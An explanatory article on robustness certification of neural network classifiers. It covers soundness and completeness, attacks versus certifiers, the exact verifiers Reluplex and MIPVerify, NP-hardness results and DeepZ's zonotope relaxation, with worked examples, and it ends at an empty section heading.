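# Soundness and completeness in neural network robustness certification, and what statistical certificates give up

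## What it means for a robustness certificate to be sound or complete

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For many trained networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the prediction. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Robustness certification tries to rule out adversarial examples by proof. Given a network, an input and a limit on how far the input may change, a certifier either proves that no change within the limit alters the prediction or returns "unknown".

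A certifier is sound if every robustness claim it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true robustness claim. Exact methods aim for both, but they take so much computing time that they are limited to fairly small networks. Faster methods are usually sound but incomplete. Methods that certify from random samples work on much larger networks, but they are sound only up to a probability of error that the user sets in advance.

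*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers, including neural networks, by solving a minimisation problem to find the harmful change. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Many of the defences that followed withstood the attacks of their day, until somebody built a stronger attack or tuned an old one better and showed that the networks were much less robust than they had seemed. Proving robustness offers a way out of that cycle. The earliest attempt known to Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, is Zakrzewski's from 2001, for simple networks with one hidden layer. Proofs for networks of any real interest became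 feasible only around 2017.

### A claim about every point

A robustness proof must specify its perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that an adversary may use. This is usually every point within some distance (the radius) of the original. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel, the ordinary straight-line distance, or the sum of the sizes of all the changes. For an input made of just two numbers, the resulting sets are a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

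Now take an input x₀ with perturbation set B, and let c be the class that the network predicts at x₀. The margin at a point x is the score of c minus the score of its strongest rival:

m(x) = score of c at x − highest score of any other class at x.

While the margin is positive, the prediction is still c. So x₀ is robust exactly when m(x) > 0 for every x in B, which is the same as saying that the minimum of m over B is positive. (At a margin of exactly zero two classes tie, and the slightest push can tip the prediction.)

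This reduces a question about infinitely many points to a question about one number. A procedure that finds the minimum exactly can decide every case, while one that finds only a lower bound can certify the input only when the bound is positive. When the bound is negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the procedure can't determine whether the input is robust.

A robust prediction can be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, a certificate establishes only that it will also classify every other input in the neighbourhood as a dog. Brau and colleagues see no current method that comes close to certifying correctness. Researchers therefore mostly report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the certifier proves robust at a stated radius.

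Because the claim covers every point in the set, one point where the prediction changes is enough to refute it. Finding that the prediction stays the same at some of the points does not prove the claim, and there are too many points to check them all. Much of this research uses small grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. Even if an adversary could only push each of the 784 pixels fully up or fully down within the limit, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits.

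An attack searches for a counterexample, typically by starting somewhere in the perturbation set and following the slope of the margin downhill. If it reaches a point with a negative margin, the network is not robust on that set. If it doesn't, we know only that the minimum margin is no higher than the lowest one the attack found. The minimum could be much lower, and a better attack may later reveal that. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra on ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that this is a problem in practice, using test cases with planted counterexamples that were trained to stay hidden from standard attacks. Testing with random noise is weaker still, because adversarial changes take little computation to find but, as Brau and colleagues note, rarely turn up by chance.

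### Four outcomes, and some useless certifiers

The definitions follow Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*:

- A certifier is **sound** if, for every input, the answer "robust" implies that the input is robust.
- A certifier is **complete** if, for every input, the input's being robust implies that the answer is "robust".

It is the same implication, run in opposite directions. An input is either robust or not, and the certifier either certifies it or doesn't, which leaves four cases:

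| | The input is robust | The input is not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is "robust"** | Correct certificate | False certificate (impossible if the certifier is sound) |
| **The answer is "unknown"** | A true claim left unproved (impossible if the certifier is complete) | Correct refusal |

If a sound but incomplete certifier returns "unknown", the input may be robust or vulnerable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) notes that a refusal to certify does not imply that the input is vulnerable.

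Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that returns "robust" for every input is complete, because every robust input receives a certificate, but it is unsound on any network with at least one non-robust input. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, because it never issues a certificate. Judging a certifier therefore requires knowing both whether it is sound and how many inputs it certifies.

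A more realistic example is a procedure that runs an attack and answers "robust" if it finds no counterexample. A robust input has no counterexamples, so the procedure always answers "robust" and is therefore complete. But the attack may miss a counterexample on a non-robust input, and the procedure then issues a false certificate. Szász and colleagues accordingly classify heuristic attacks as complete and unsound.

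This is why an attack and a sound certifier work well together. Li and colleagues describe them as approaching the true robustness from two sides, the attack overestimating it and the certifier underestimating it. Suppose that out of 100 images, an attack breaks 30 and a sound certifier proves 55 robust. Then between 55 and 70 of the images are robust, and the remaining 15 are unresolved.

A false certificate leads a user to rely on a prediction that an adversary can overturn, and nothing in the output reveals the error. An "unknown" is visible, but someone has to deal with it. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, consider systems that run a certifier on each prediction and switch to a fallback, such as a human operator, whenever the certifier abstains. They planted backdoors in networks during training, so that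 a trigger pattern in the input would make certification fail. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. The attack makes the model unavailable and shifts its work to the fallback, without requiring any false certificates.

Software can issue false certificates even when its underlying mathematics is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents an example in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. Their code adds an extra output to the network, which should outscore all the real classes whenever the prediction is not robust. On a toy network, the input 0 gives both classes a score of 0. This input is exactly on the decision boundary, so it is about as far from robust as an input can be, but the code certified it at every radius because it handled the tie incorrectly.

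Many verifiers have a third answer, "not robust", which comes with a counterexample, and definitions of soundness and completeness differ once it is included. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard for completeness, under which the solver must never return "unknown" and must report a violation only when one exists. They treat termination, the guarantee that the solver finishes, as a separate property. For Brau and colleagues, a complete verifier supplies a counterexample whenever the input is not robust. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) extends soundness to both kinds of answer, so both proofs and counterexamples must be valid, and defines completeness as the ability to decide every case in finite time.

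These differences matter little if a certifier certifies every robust input and always finishes. If such a certifier finishes with "unknown", the input cannot be robust, because a robust input would have been certified. The user gets no counterexample but still learns that the input is not robust. In practice, however, a complete method may reach a time limit and return "unknown", which then gives no information about whether the input is robust.

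Probabilistic certification weakens the soundness requirement. Li and colleagues define a deterministic verifier as one that never certifies a non-robust input, and a probabilistic verifier as one that has at least a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, of not certifying such an input. Certificates based on random samples are probabilistic.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Singh, Gehr and colleagues divided verifiers into complete and incomplete in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), which introduced the fast verifier DeepZ. Complete verifiers, they wrote, "do not have false positives" but scale poorly, because they rely on solvers for logical formulas that contain arithmetic, optimisation with integer variables, or repeated subdivision of the input region, all of which require heavy computation. Incomplete verifiers scale better but can produce false positives.

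By "false positive", Singh and colleagues mean a property that holds but that the verifier could not prove because its approximation was too coarse, as their next section explains. This is the bottom left cell of the table above. If "positive" is taken to mean a certificate, the passage could be misread as a warning that fast verifiers certify inputs that are not robust. The distinction takes soundness for granted and concerns only how many true claims a verifier leaves unproved, and how much computing it takes to leave fewer.

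"Sound" and "complete" are terms from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it proves all of them. Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), applies these ideas almost unchanged to neural networks by writing the network and the desired property as a single formula. Soundness means that if the formula is valid, the property is true. Completeness means that if the formula is not valid, an assignment of values that makes it false gives a counterexample to the property, as long as the logic can express every function in the network exactly. In the book's example, the network is f(x) = x, the input lies within 0.1 of 1, and the claim that the output is at least 1 is refuted by the assignment x = 0.99.

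The term "false positive" reached robustness certification through program analysis, the automatic search for errors in software. A program can behave in unboundedly many ways, so an analyser based on abstract interpretation, the framework on which DeepZ builds, replaces the set of real behaviours with a larger, simpler set that contains them, called a relaxation. If the larger set contains no error, neither does the program. If it does contain one, the tool raises an alarm, whether the error is real or a product of the simplification. Users of such tools call an alarm a positive and a false alarm a false positive. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains this in terms of hypothesis testing, where the hypothesis is that something undesirable can happen. In these terms, a sound verifier never misses a real possibility of this kind, and a complete verifier never raises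 a false alarm.

Much of the machine-learning literature uses the opposite convention. Li and colleagues count certifying a truly robust input as a true positive, so a false certificate is a false positive. *FAME* (2026) defines soundness as "no false positives". Lorenz and colleagues call a robust input without a certificate a false negative. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) instead follows the 2018 usage and reports that incomplete verification often leads to false positives.

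| | If an alarm is the positive | If a certificate is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| **A false certificate is a** | false negative | false positive |
| **A robust input left at "unknown" is a** | false positive | false negative |
| **Usage found in** | Singh and colleagues; *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*; *Robust Machine Learning Systems* | Li and colleagues; *FAME*; Lorenz and colleagues |

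Either convention is acceptable, but "false positive" is ambiguous in this field unless the reader knows which one the writer follows. The terms "false certificate" and "unknown" avoid this ambiguity.

Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" in a second sense. They sort algorithms into three groups. An unsound algorithm can only prove some false properties false, an incomplete one can only prove some true properties true, and a complete one reports all the correct properties. Their unsound algorithms are attacks. By the definitions above, however, an attack that reports the counterexamples it finds and otherwise returns "unknown" is sound, because it never certifies anything. It becomes unsound when someone treats its failure to find a counterexample as a certificate.

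*Robust Machine Learning Systems* warns against confusing an attack with an incomplete verifier, although both leave some cases undecided. An attack tests the network on selected inputs, while an incomplete verifier proves something about a simplified version of the network. When the simplification is a relaxation, the proof covers every input in the set.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

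Most verification research deals with networks built from one simple nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Everything else in such a network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Its input region divides into pieces, and on each piece the output changes linearly with the input.

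Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs, whose output is the margin between two classes:

f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 0.6, and the perturbation set is everything within distance 1 of it. For x below 0, both ReLUs return zero and the margin stays at 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5, only ReLU(x) is active, so the margin is 0.6 − x and falls to 0.1. From 0.5 to 1, both are active and the margin is 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, which is positive, so the input is robust and a complete certifier has to certify it.

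Replacing 0.6 with 0.4 lowers the whole graph by 0.2. The minimum becomes −0.1 and every x above 0.4 is a counterexample, so the input is not robust and a sound certifier must not certify it.

Suppose an attack on the 0.4 network starts at the original input, x = 0, and follows the slope of the margin downhill. The slope is zero to the left of 0, and software usually treats it as zero at 0 too, where ReLU has a corner, so the attack never moves. It finds no counterexample, although counterexamples fill 30% of the interval, and anyone who reads the result as a certificate has a false one. With sensible step sizes, the attack would have succeeded from any starting point to the right of 0.

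A simple sound certifier errs in the other direction, by failing to certify some robust networks. If the margin changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, for each unit of change in the input, then the prediction cannot change within a distance of m(x₀)/L. The Lipschitz-bounded networks that Brau and colleagues survey rely on this principle. A quick way to bound L is to multiply together the largest amplification of each layer. In the example, each of the two layers can stretch a change by a factor of √2, so L = 2. The certified radius for the 0.6 network is then 0.6/2 = 0.3. This certificate is valid but very cautious, since the network's margin never falls below 0.1 however far x moves. At radius 1, the certifier returns "unknown" for both the 0.6 and 0.4 networks.

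Using the steepest slope that actually occurs, which is 1, doubles the certified radius to 0.6, still short of 1. The 0.6 network is robust because, past x = 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) raises the margin exactly as fast as ReLU(x) lowers it. To certify this input at radius 1, a method has to account for both units receiving the same x.

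## Exact certification with Reluplex and MIPVerify

An exact method can keep the two ReLUs of the example network tied to the same x by treating each combination of their states as a separate case. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. (At zero the two states agree.) Fixing every state makes the margin linear in the input, and a few linear inequalities mark out where the case applies. For the 0.6 network there are four cases:

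| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Where the case applies | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 − x | 0.1 |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| inactive | active | nowhere | none | none |

Minimising a linear function under linear inequalities is called linear programming, and computers do it quickly even with many variables. Solving one linear program per case and taking the lowest answer gives the exact minimum margin. This is sound because every point of the perturbation set falls into some case, and complete because each linear program finds the true minimum for its case. The perturbation set must have flat sides, like the square or the diamond, because the disc leads to quadratic problems.

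Each ReLU doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them are empty, like the last row of the table, but a solver still has to show that they are empty. Reluplex and MIPVerify skip most of the cases and still give exact answers.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds its solver on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The solver searches for a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the input is robust.

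Simplex works on variables, each with a lower and an upper bound, and linear equations that link them. It keeps a trial value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may break the bounds. At each step, simplex moves an out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable has room to compensate, the problem has no solution.

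Reluplex adds two variables for each ReLU, its input z and its output y, and at first lets them disagree. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run simplex until every variable is within its bounds, ignoring the rule that y = max(z, 0).
2. If every pair happens to obey the rule, stop. The trial values describe a real run of the network, and its input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, repair a broken pair by changing z or y. This may push another variable out of bounds, so go back to step 1.
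4. If the same pair keeps breaking (Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs), split the problem in two, with the ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other.
5. Discard any subproblem that has no solution. If none is left, there is no counterexample.

Suppose the solver must find an x between −1 and 1 for which the 0.4 network has a margin of −0.05 or less. The equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = x − 0.5 and margin = 0.4 − y₁ + y₂. The solver starts from x = 0 with y₁ and y₂ at zero, which gives a margin of 0.4. Raising y₁ to 0.45 lowers the margin to −0.05 but violates y₁ = max(0, z₁), because z₁ is still 0. To repair this, the solver raises z₁ to 0.45, which changes x to 0.45 and z₂ to −0.05. Since z₂ is negative, y₂ should be zero, and it already is. The solver has therefore found a counterexample, x = 0.45, without splitting.

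The 0.6 network is harder because it has no counterexample. Reluplex searches for an input with a margin of 0 or less. In one possible run, it raises y₁ and then x to 0.6. This makes z₂ 0.1, so y₂ has to rise to 0.1, which brings the margin back to 0.1. Raising y₁ and x to 0.7 forces y₂ up to 0.2, and the margin is 0.1 again. This continues until the fifth repair of the first pair, at x = 1, when Reluplex splits. If the first ReLU is inactive, the margin is at least 0.6. If it is active, a second split leaves two subproblems, each with a minimum margin of 0.1. None of the three subproblems has a solution, so the input is robust.

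Reluplex also narrows the bounds on its variables as it goes. Once the bounds show that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. They proved the procedure sound and complete, and the limit on repairs guarantees that it finishes. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but their program used rounded numbers. They acknowledged this gap, which a later section discusses.

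### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

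Most of the properties were rules covering whole regions of the airspace. One required a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and Reluplex proved it in 5.4 hours for the one network it applied to. Another limited the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower (the network recommends the action with the lowest score). Reluplex proved that property for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. In a third search, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table.

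The Reluplex paper also reports robustness tests around five inputs to one network. Proof time rose steeply with the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and four hours at radius 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved robustness at radius 0.025 in ten minutes and found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds, so the distance to the nearest counterexample is between those two radii.

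Existing solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Of four general solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, two solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that handles whole-number variables, solved three in a second each and timed out whenever it had to split cases. But Katz and colleagues encoded the queries for Gurobi using "a very large positive constant" where they could have used actual limits on each ReLU's input. MIPVerify, which also runs on Gurobi, gets much of its speed from using those limits.

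### MIPVerify: one binary variable per undecided ReLU

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of each ReLU over the perturbation set. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always active and y = z. If u is at most zero, it is always inactive and y = 0. Only when l is negative and u is positive is the ReLU undecided. It then gets a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

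y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The two values of a together reproduce the ReLU exactly. When a = 0, the second and third inequalities force y = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the first and fourth force y = z, and the second then requires z ≥ 0.

In the example network, the first ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 and the second's between −1.5 and 0.5, so both are undecided. The program is to minimise 0.6 − y₁ + y₂ for x between −1 and 1, subject to

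- y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≤ a₁, y₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁;
- y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂, y₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂).

A solver typically begins by letting a₁ and a₂ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its minimum is −0.15, at x = 0.5 with a₁ = y₁ = 0.75. The real ReLU outputs 0.5 there, so −0.15 is only a lower bound on the margin, and because it is negative, it doesn't settle whether the input is robust. The solver therefore tries both values of a₁. With a₁ = 0, y₁ is zero and the margin is at least 0.6. With a₁ = 1, y₁ equals x, and the margin 0.6 − x + y₂ is at least 0.1, because y₂ is at least zero and at least x − 0.5. The minimum is therefore 0.1, which proves the input robust without branching on a₂.

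For the 0.4 network, the same steps give a minimum margin of 0.4 with a₁ = 0 and −0.1 with a₁ = 1. The solver can return x = 0.5 as the counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network, which gives 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1. A certificate is harder to check. MIPVerify can also find the distance to the nearest counterexample, called the minimum distortion. Here it is 0.4, because the margin reaches zero at x = 0.4.

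Tight values of l and u can remove binary variables. If x may move only 0.4 from the origin, the second ReLU's input stays between −0.9 and −0.1, so the ReLU is always inactive and a₂ disappears. Tight bounds also strengthen the first linear program. If we replace the first ReLU's bounds with −10 and 10, the encoding is still correct, but the starting bound drops from −0.15 to −4.65. In a large network, such weak bounds make the solver branch far more often before it can discard anything.

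MIPVerify therefore computes bounds on each ReLU's input before it starts the search. It uses interval arithmetic first, which is fast but crude, and solves linear programs for tighter bounds only where the sign of the input is still undetermined. In tests by Tjeng and colleagues on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, MIPVerify took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images, ignoring the perturbation set, and to 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|.

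*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) describes a tighter, ideal encoding of a single ReLU that also uses one binary variable but requires exponentially many inequalities. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still builds on the original four inequalities to verify several inputs together, and describes MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs.

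### The first exact results on handwritten digits

Using MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues determined for the first time exactly how many test images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, an adversary could make a classifier get wrong. The table gives their results for four networks with the same design, each trained for the radius shown. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The error includes images the network misclassifies even without an adversary.

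| Radius | Error found by a strong attack | Exact error | Upper limit from an earlier certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 was therefore 95.62%, and no better verifier could raise it. At radius 0.4, the attack had missed almost ten percentage points of vulnerable images, and the earlier certifier had failed to certify more than thirteen points of robust ones. Running MIPVerify on the full test set at radius 0.1 took about ten hours on eight processors. It was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on two small digit classifiers that both could handle.

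A network's size alone was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, MIPVerify reached its 20-minute limit for only 0.31% of the images. That network misclassified 73% of the images even without an adversary, so the result mattered more for its scale than for its certificates. On a network with just 500 ReLUs, MIPVerify ran out of time on 16% of the images. On average, about 298 of those 500 ReLUs were undecided, and the bounds could not rule out any rival class. Two networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training averaged 121 and 546 undecided ReLUs, and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image. These limits date from 2017 and 2018.

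### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

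The problem is to decide whether some input in one given region produces an output in another, as a counterexample would. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in Katz and colleagues' original proof that this problem is NP-complete. When the answer is yes, a list of the active ReLUs serves as a short proof, because a single linear program can then check whether a suitable input exists. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the proof, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits.

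The other half of the proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three different variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of its three terms, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. A construction by Sälzer and Lange, rewritten as a margin, is

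m(x) = Σᵢ (½ − |xᵢ − ½|) + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

Since |x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), one hidden layer is enough. Neither sum can be negative. The first is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second only if every clause has a sum of at least 1, so the margin reaches zero exactly where the inputs form a satisfying assignment. If the formula has no solution, the margin stays at 1 or above, so subtracting ½ turns the tie at zero into a clear change of class. The input with every xᵢ = ½ is therefore robust at radius ½ if and only if the formula has no solution, and a fast exact certifier would solve 3-SAT. Without the first sum, three inputs of ⅓ could pass for a true clause. Katz and colleagues had included a component to prevent this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it allowed every value between 0 and 1.

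Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even approximating the minimum distortion can be hard. Let r be the radius a method certifies and r₀ the true minimum distortion. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee, for every network with n neurons, that r₀/r is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth and doesn't give a limit for any particular size. It covers only distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The paper's fast bounds, measured by the largest change to a pixel, were on average within a factor of two to three of Reluplex's exact values on digit networks with 40 or 60 hidden neurons.

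If P ≠ NP, no certifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every network and input. A sound certifier that always runs in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some robust input, and by the result of Weng and colleagues, there are networks on which its certified radius is far smaller than the true one. Exact methods that sometimes take exponential time, such as Reluplex and MIPVerify, remain possible. Fast exact methods are also possible for restricted cases. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

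Trained networks need not resemble the ones in the proofs. In the 3-SAT network, every ReLU can be either active or inactive over the perturbation set, so computing bounds first doesn't fix the state of any of them. In the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the bounds fixed the state of all but about 121, and MIPVerify finished without branching for more than 95% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues also made the harder network with 500 ReLUs easier to verify by setting the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. This cut the share of images that ran out of time from 16% to 3%, while ordinary test error rose from 4.18% to 4.22%.

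## Fast sound certification with DeepZ, and why it is incomplete

Exact solvers spend most of their time on undecided ReLUs, which can be either active or inactive over the perturbation set. A fast certifier replaces each undecided ReLU with an approximation that contains its real behaviour, without working out which inputs activate it. This takes only one pass through the network, but leaves some robust inputs unproved. DeepZ (Singh et al., 2018) is a fast certifier based on abstract interpretation.

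Abstract interpretation runs the network on a set of inputs that contains the whole perturbation set, instead of on a single input. Each operation in the network has a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes a set containing every possible input to the operation and returns a set containing every possible output. After the last layer, the resulting set contains every margin the network can produce. It usually contains other values too, because the rules work only with sets of a simple shape and the true set of outputs rarely has that shape.

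As with any relaxation, the input is robust if every margin in the final set is positive. A negative margin may be real or an artifact of the approximation, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the set alone, so the certifier must return "unknown".

### From intervals to zonotopes

The simplest shape is an interval, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. In the 0.6 network from the earlier sections, the margin is 0.6 − y₁ + y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 0.5 for y₂, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. The margin could equal −0.4 only if y₁ were 1, which requires x = 1, and y₂ were 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. No input meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic can't rule out this combination because the intervals don't record that y₁ and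 y₂ depend on the same x.

Intervals lose this information even without any ReLUs. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. The difference between x and x − 0.5 is always 0.5, but subtracting the second interval from the first gives [−1.5, 2.5].

A zonotope avoids this by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols:

q = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₚεₚ, with each ε between −1 and 1.

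Here x = ε₁ and x − 0.5 = −0.5 + ε₁. Both contain the same ε₁, so it cancels and the difference is exactly 0.5. Multiplying by weights and adding are exact for the same reason, so the linear parts of a network add no approximation error. To find the range of a quantity, we add up the absolute values of its coefficients and go that far to either side of the centre. For an image, each pixel starts with its own symbol, multiplied by the radius. DeepZ also rounds its coefficients outward to allow for the computer's rounding errors, and we discuss the limits of this safeguard in a later section.

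### DeepZ's rule for an undecided ReLU

Gehr and colleagues had already used zonotopes on neural networks in a system called AI², but it handled ReLU slowly and imprecisely. DeepZ's main contribution was a better rule for ReLU.

As before, z is the input of a ReLU and y is its output, but l and u are now the lowest and highest values of z in the current zonotope. Only an undecided ReLU needs an approximation, because its graph has a corner between l and u that no zonotope can represent exactly. DeepZ encloses the graph in a parallelogram bounded by two lines of slope λ and the vertical lines at l and u.

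To find the best slope, look at how far ReLU(z) rises above the line λz, for λ between 0 and 1. The difference is 0 at z = 0, −λl at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u, and it changes linearly in between. The lower line can therefore be λz itself, and the gap between the two lines has to be the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The first grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the gap is smallest where they are equal:

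−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The gap is then −ul/(u − l). Since the parallelogram is u − l wide whatever the slope, the smallest gap also gives the smallest area, −ul. A line halfway up the parallelogram lies half a gap above λz, and a new noise symbol covers the half gap to either side of it:

y = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The term λz keeps the old noise symbols, so y still depends on the input. The new symbol represents the real output's unknown position between the two lines.

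DeepZ minimises the area for practical reasons. Singh and colleagues note that minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead would take too much computation and prevent the method from treating each ReLU separately. Their rule takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. Weng and colleagues' certifier, Fast-Lin, encloses the ReLU between the same two lines but does not use zonotopes. On a small digit network, DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of images robust, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Singh and colleagues also derived rules for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped functions that some networks use in place of ReLU.

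### The example network under three relaxations

For the first ReLU of the 0.6 network, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. For the second, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so λ = 0.25 and μ = 0.1875. The rule gives

- y₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- y₂ = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃
- margin = 0.6 − y₁ + y₂ = 0.4125 − 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.1875ε₃.

The lowest possible margin is 0.4125 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.275. This improves on the −0.4 from intervals only because y₁ and y₂ share the symbol ε₁. DeepZ's separate ranges for y₁ and y₂ are looser than the intervals, since they extend down to −0.5 and −0.375, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Combining those ranges without the shared symbol would give a bound of −0.775.

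A triangle fits the ReLU more closely than a parallelogram. It is defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre and a triangle is not, so using the triangle requires linear programming. MIPVerify's solver starts from this relaxation, which gives the same bound of −0.15.

| Relaxation | Lower bound on the margin, 0.6 network | Lower bound on the margin, 0.4 network | Radius up to which it certifies the 0.6 network |
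|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepZ | −0.275 | −0.475 | about 0.61 |
| Triangle | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| True minimum | 0.1 | −0.1 | no limit |

All three relaxations are sound, since none of their bounds exceeds the true minimum. At radius 1, all three return "unknown" for both the robust 0.6 network and the non-robust 0.4 network, as the Lipschitz bound did. Only a more precise certifier can prove the 0.6 network robust.

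### What DeepZ proved in 2018

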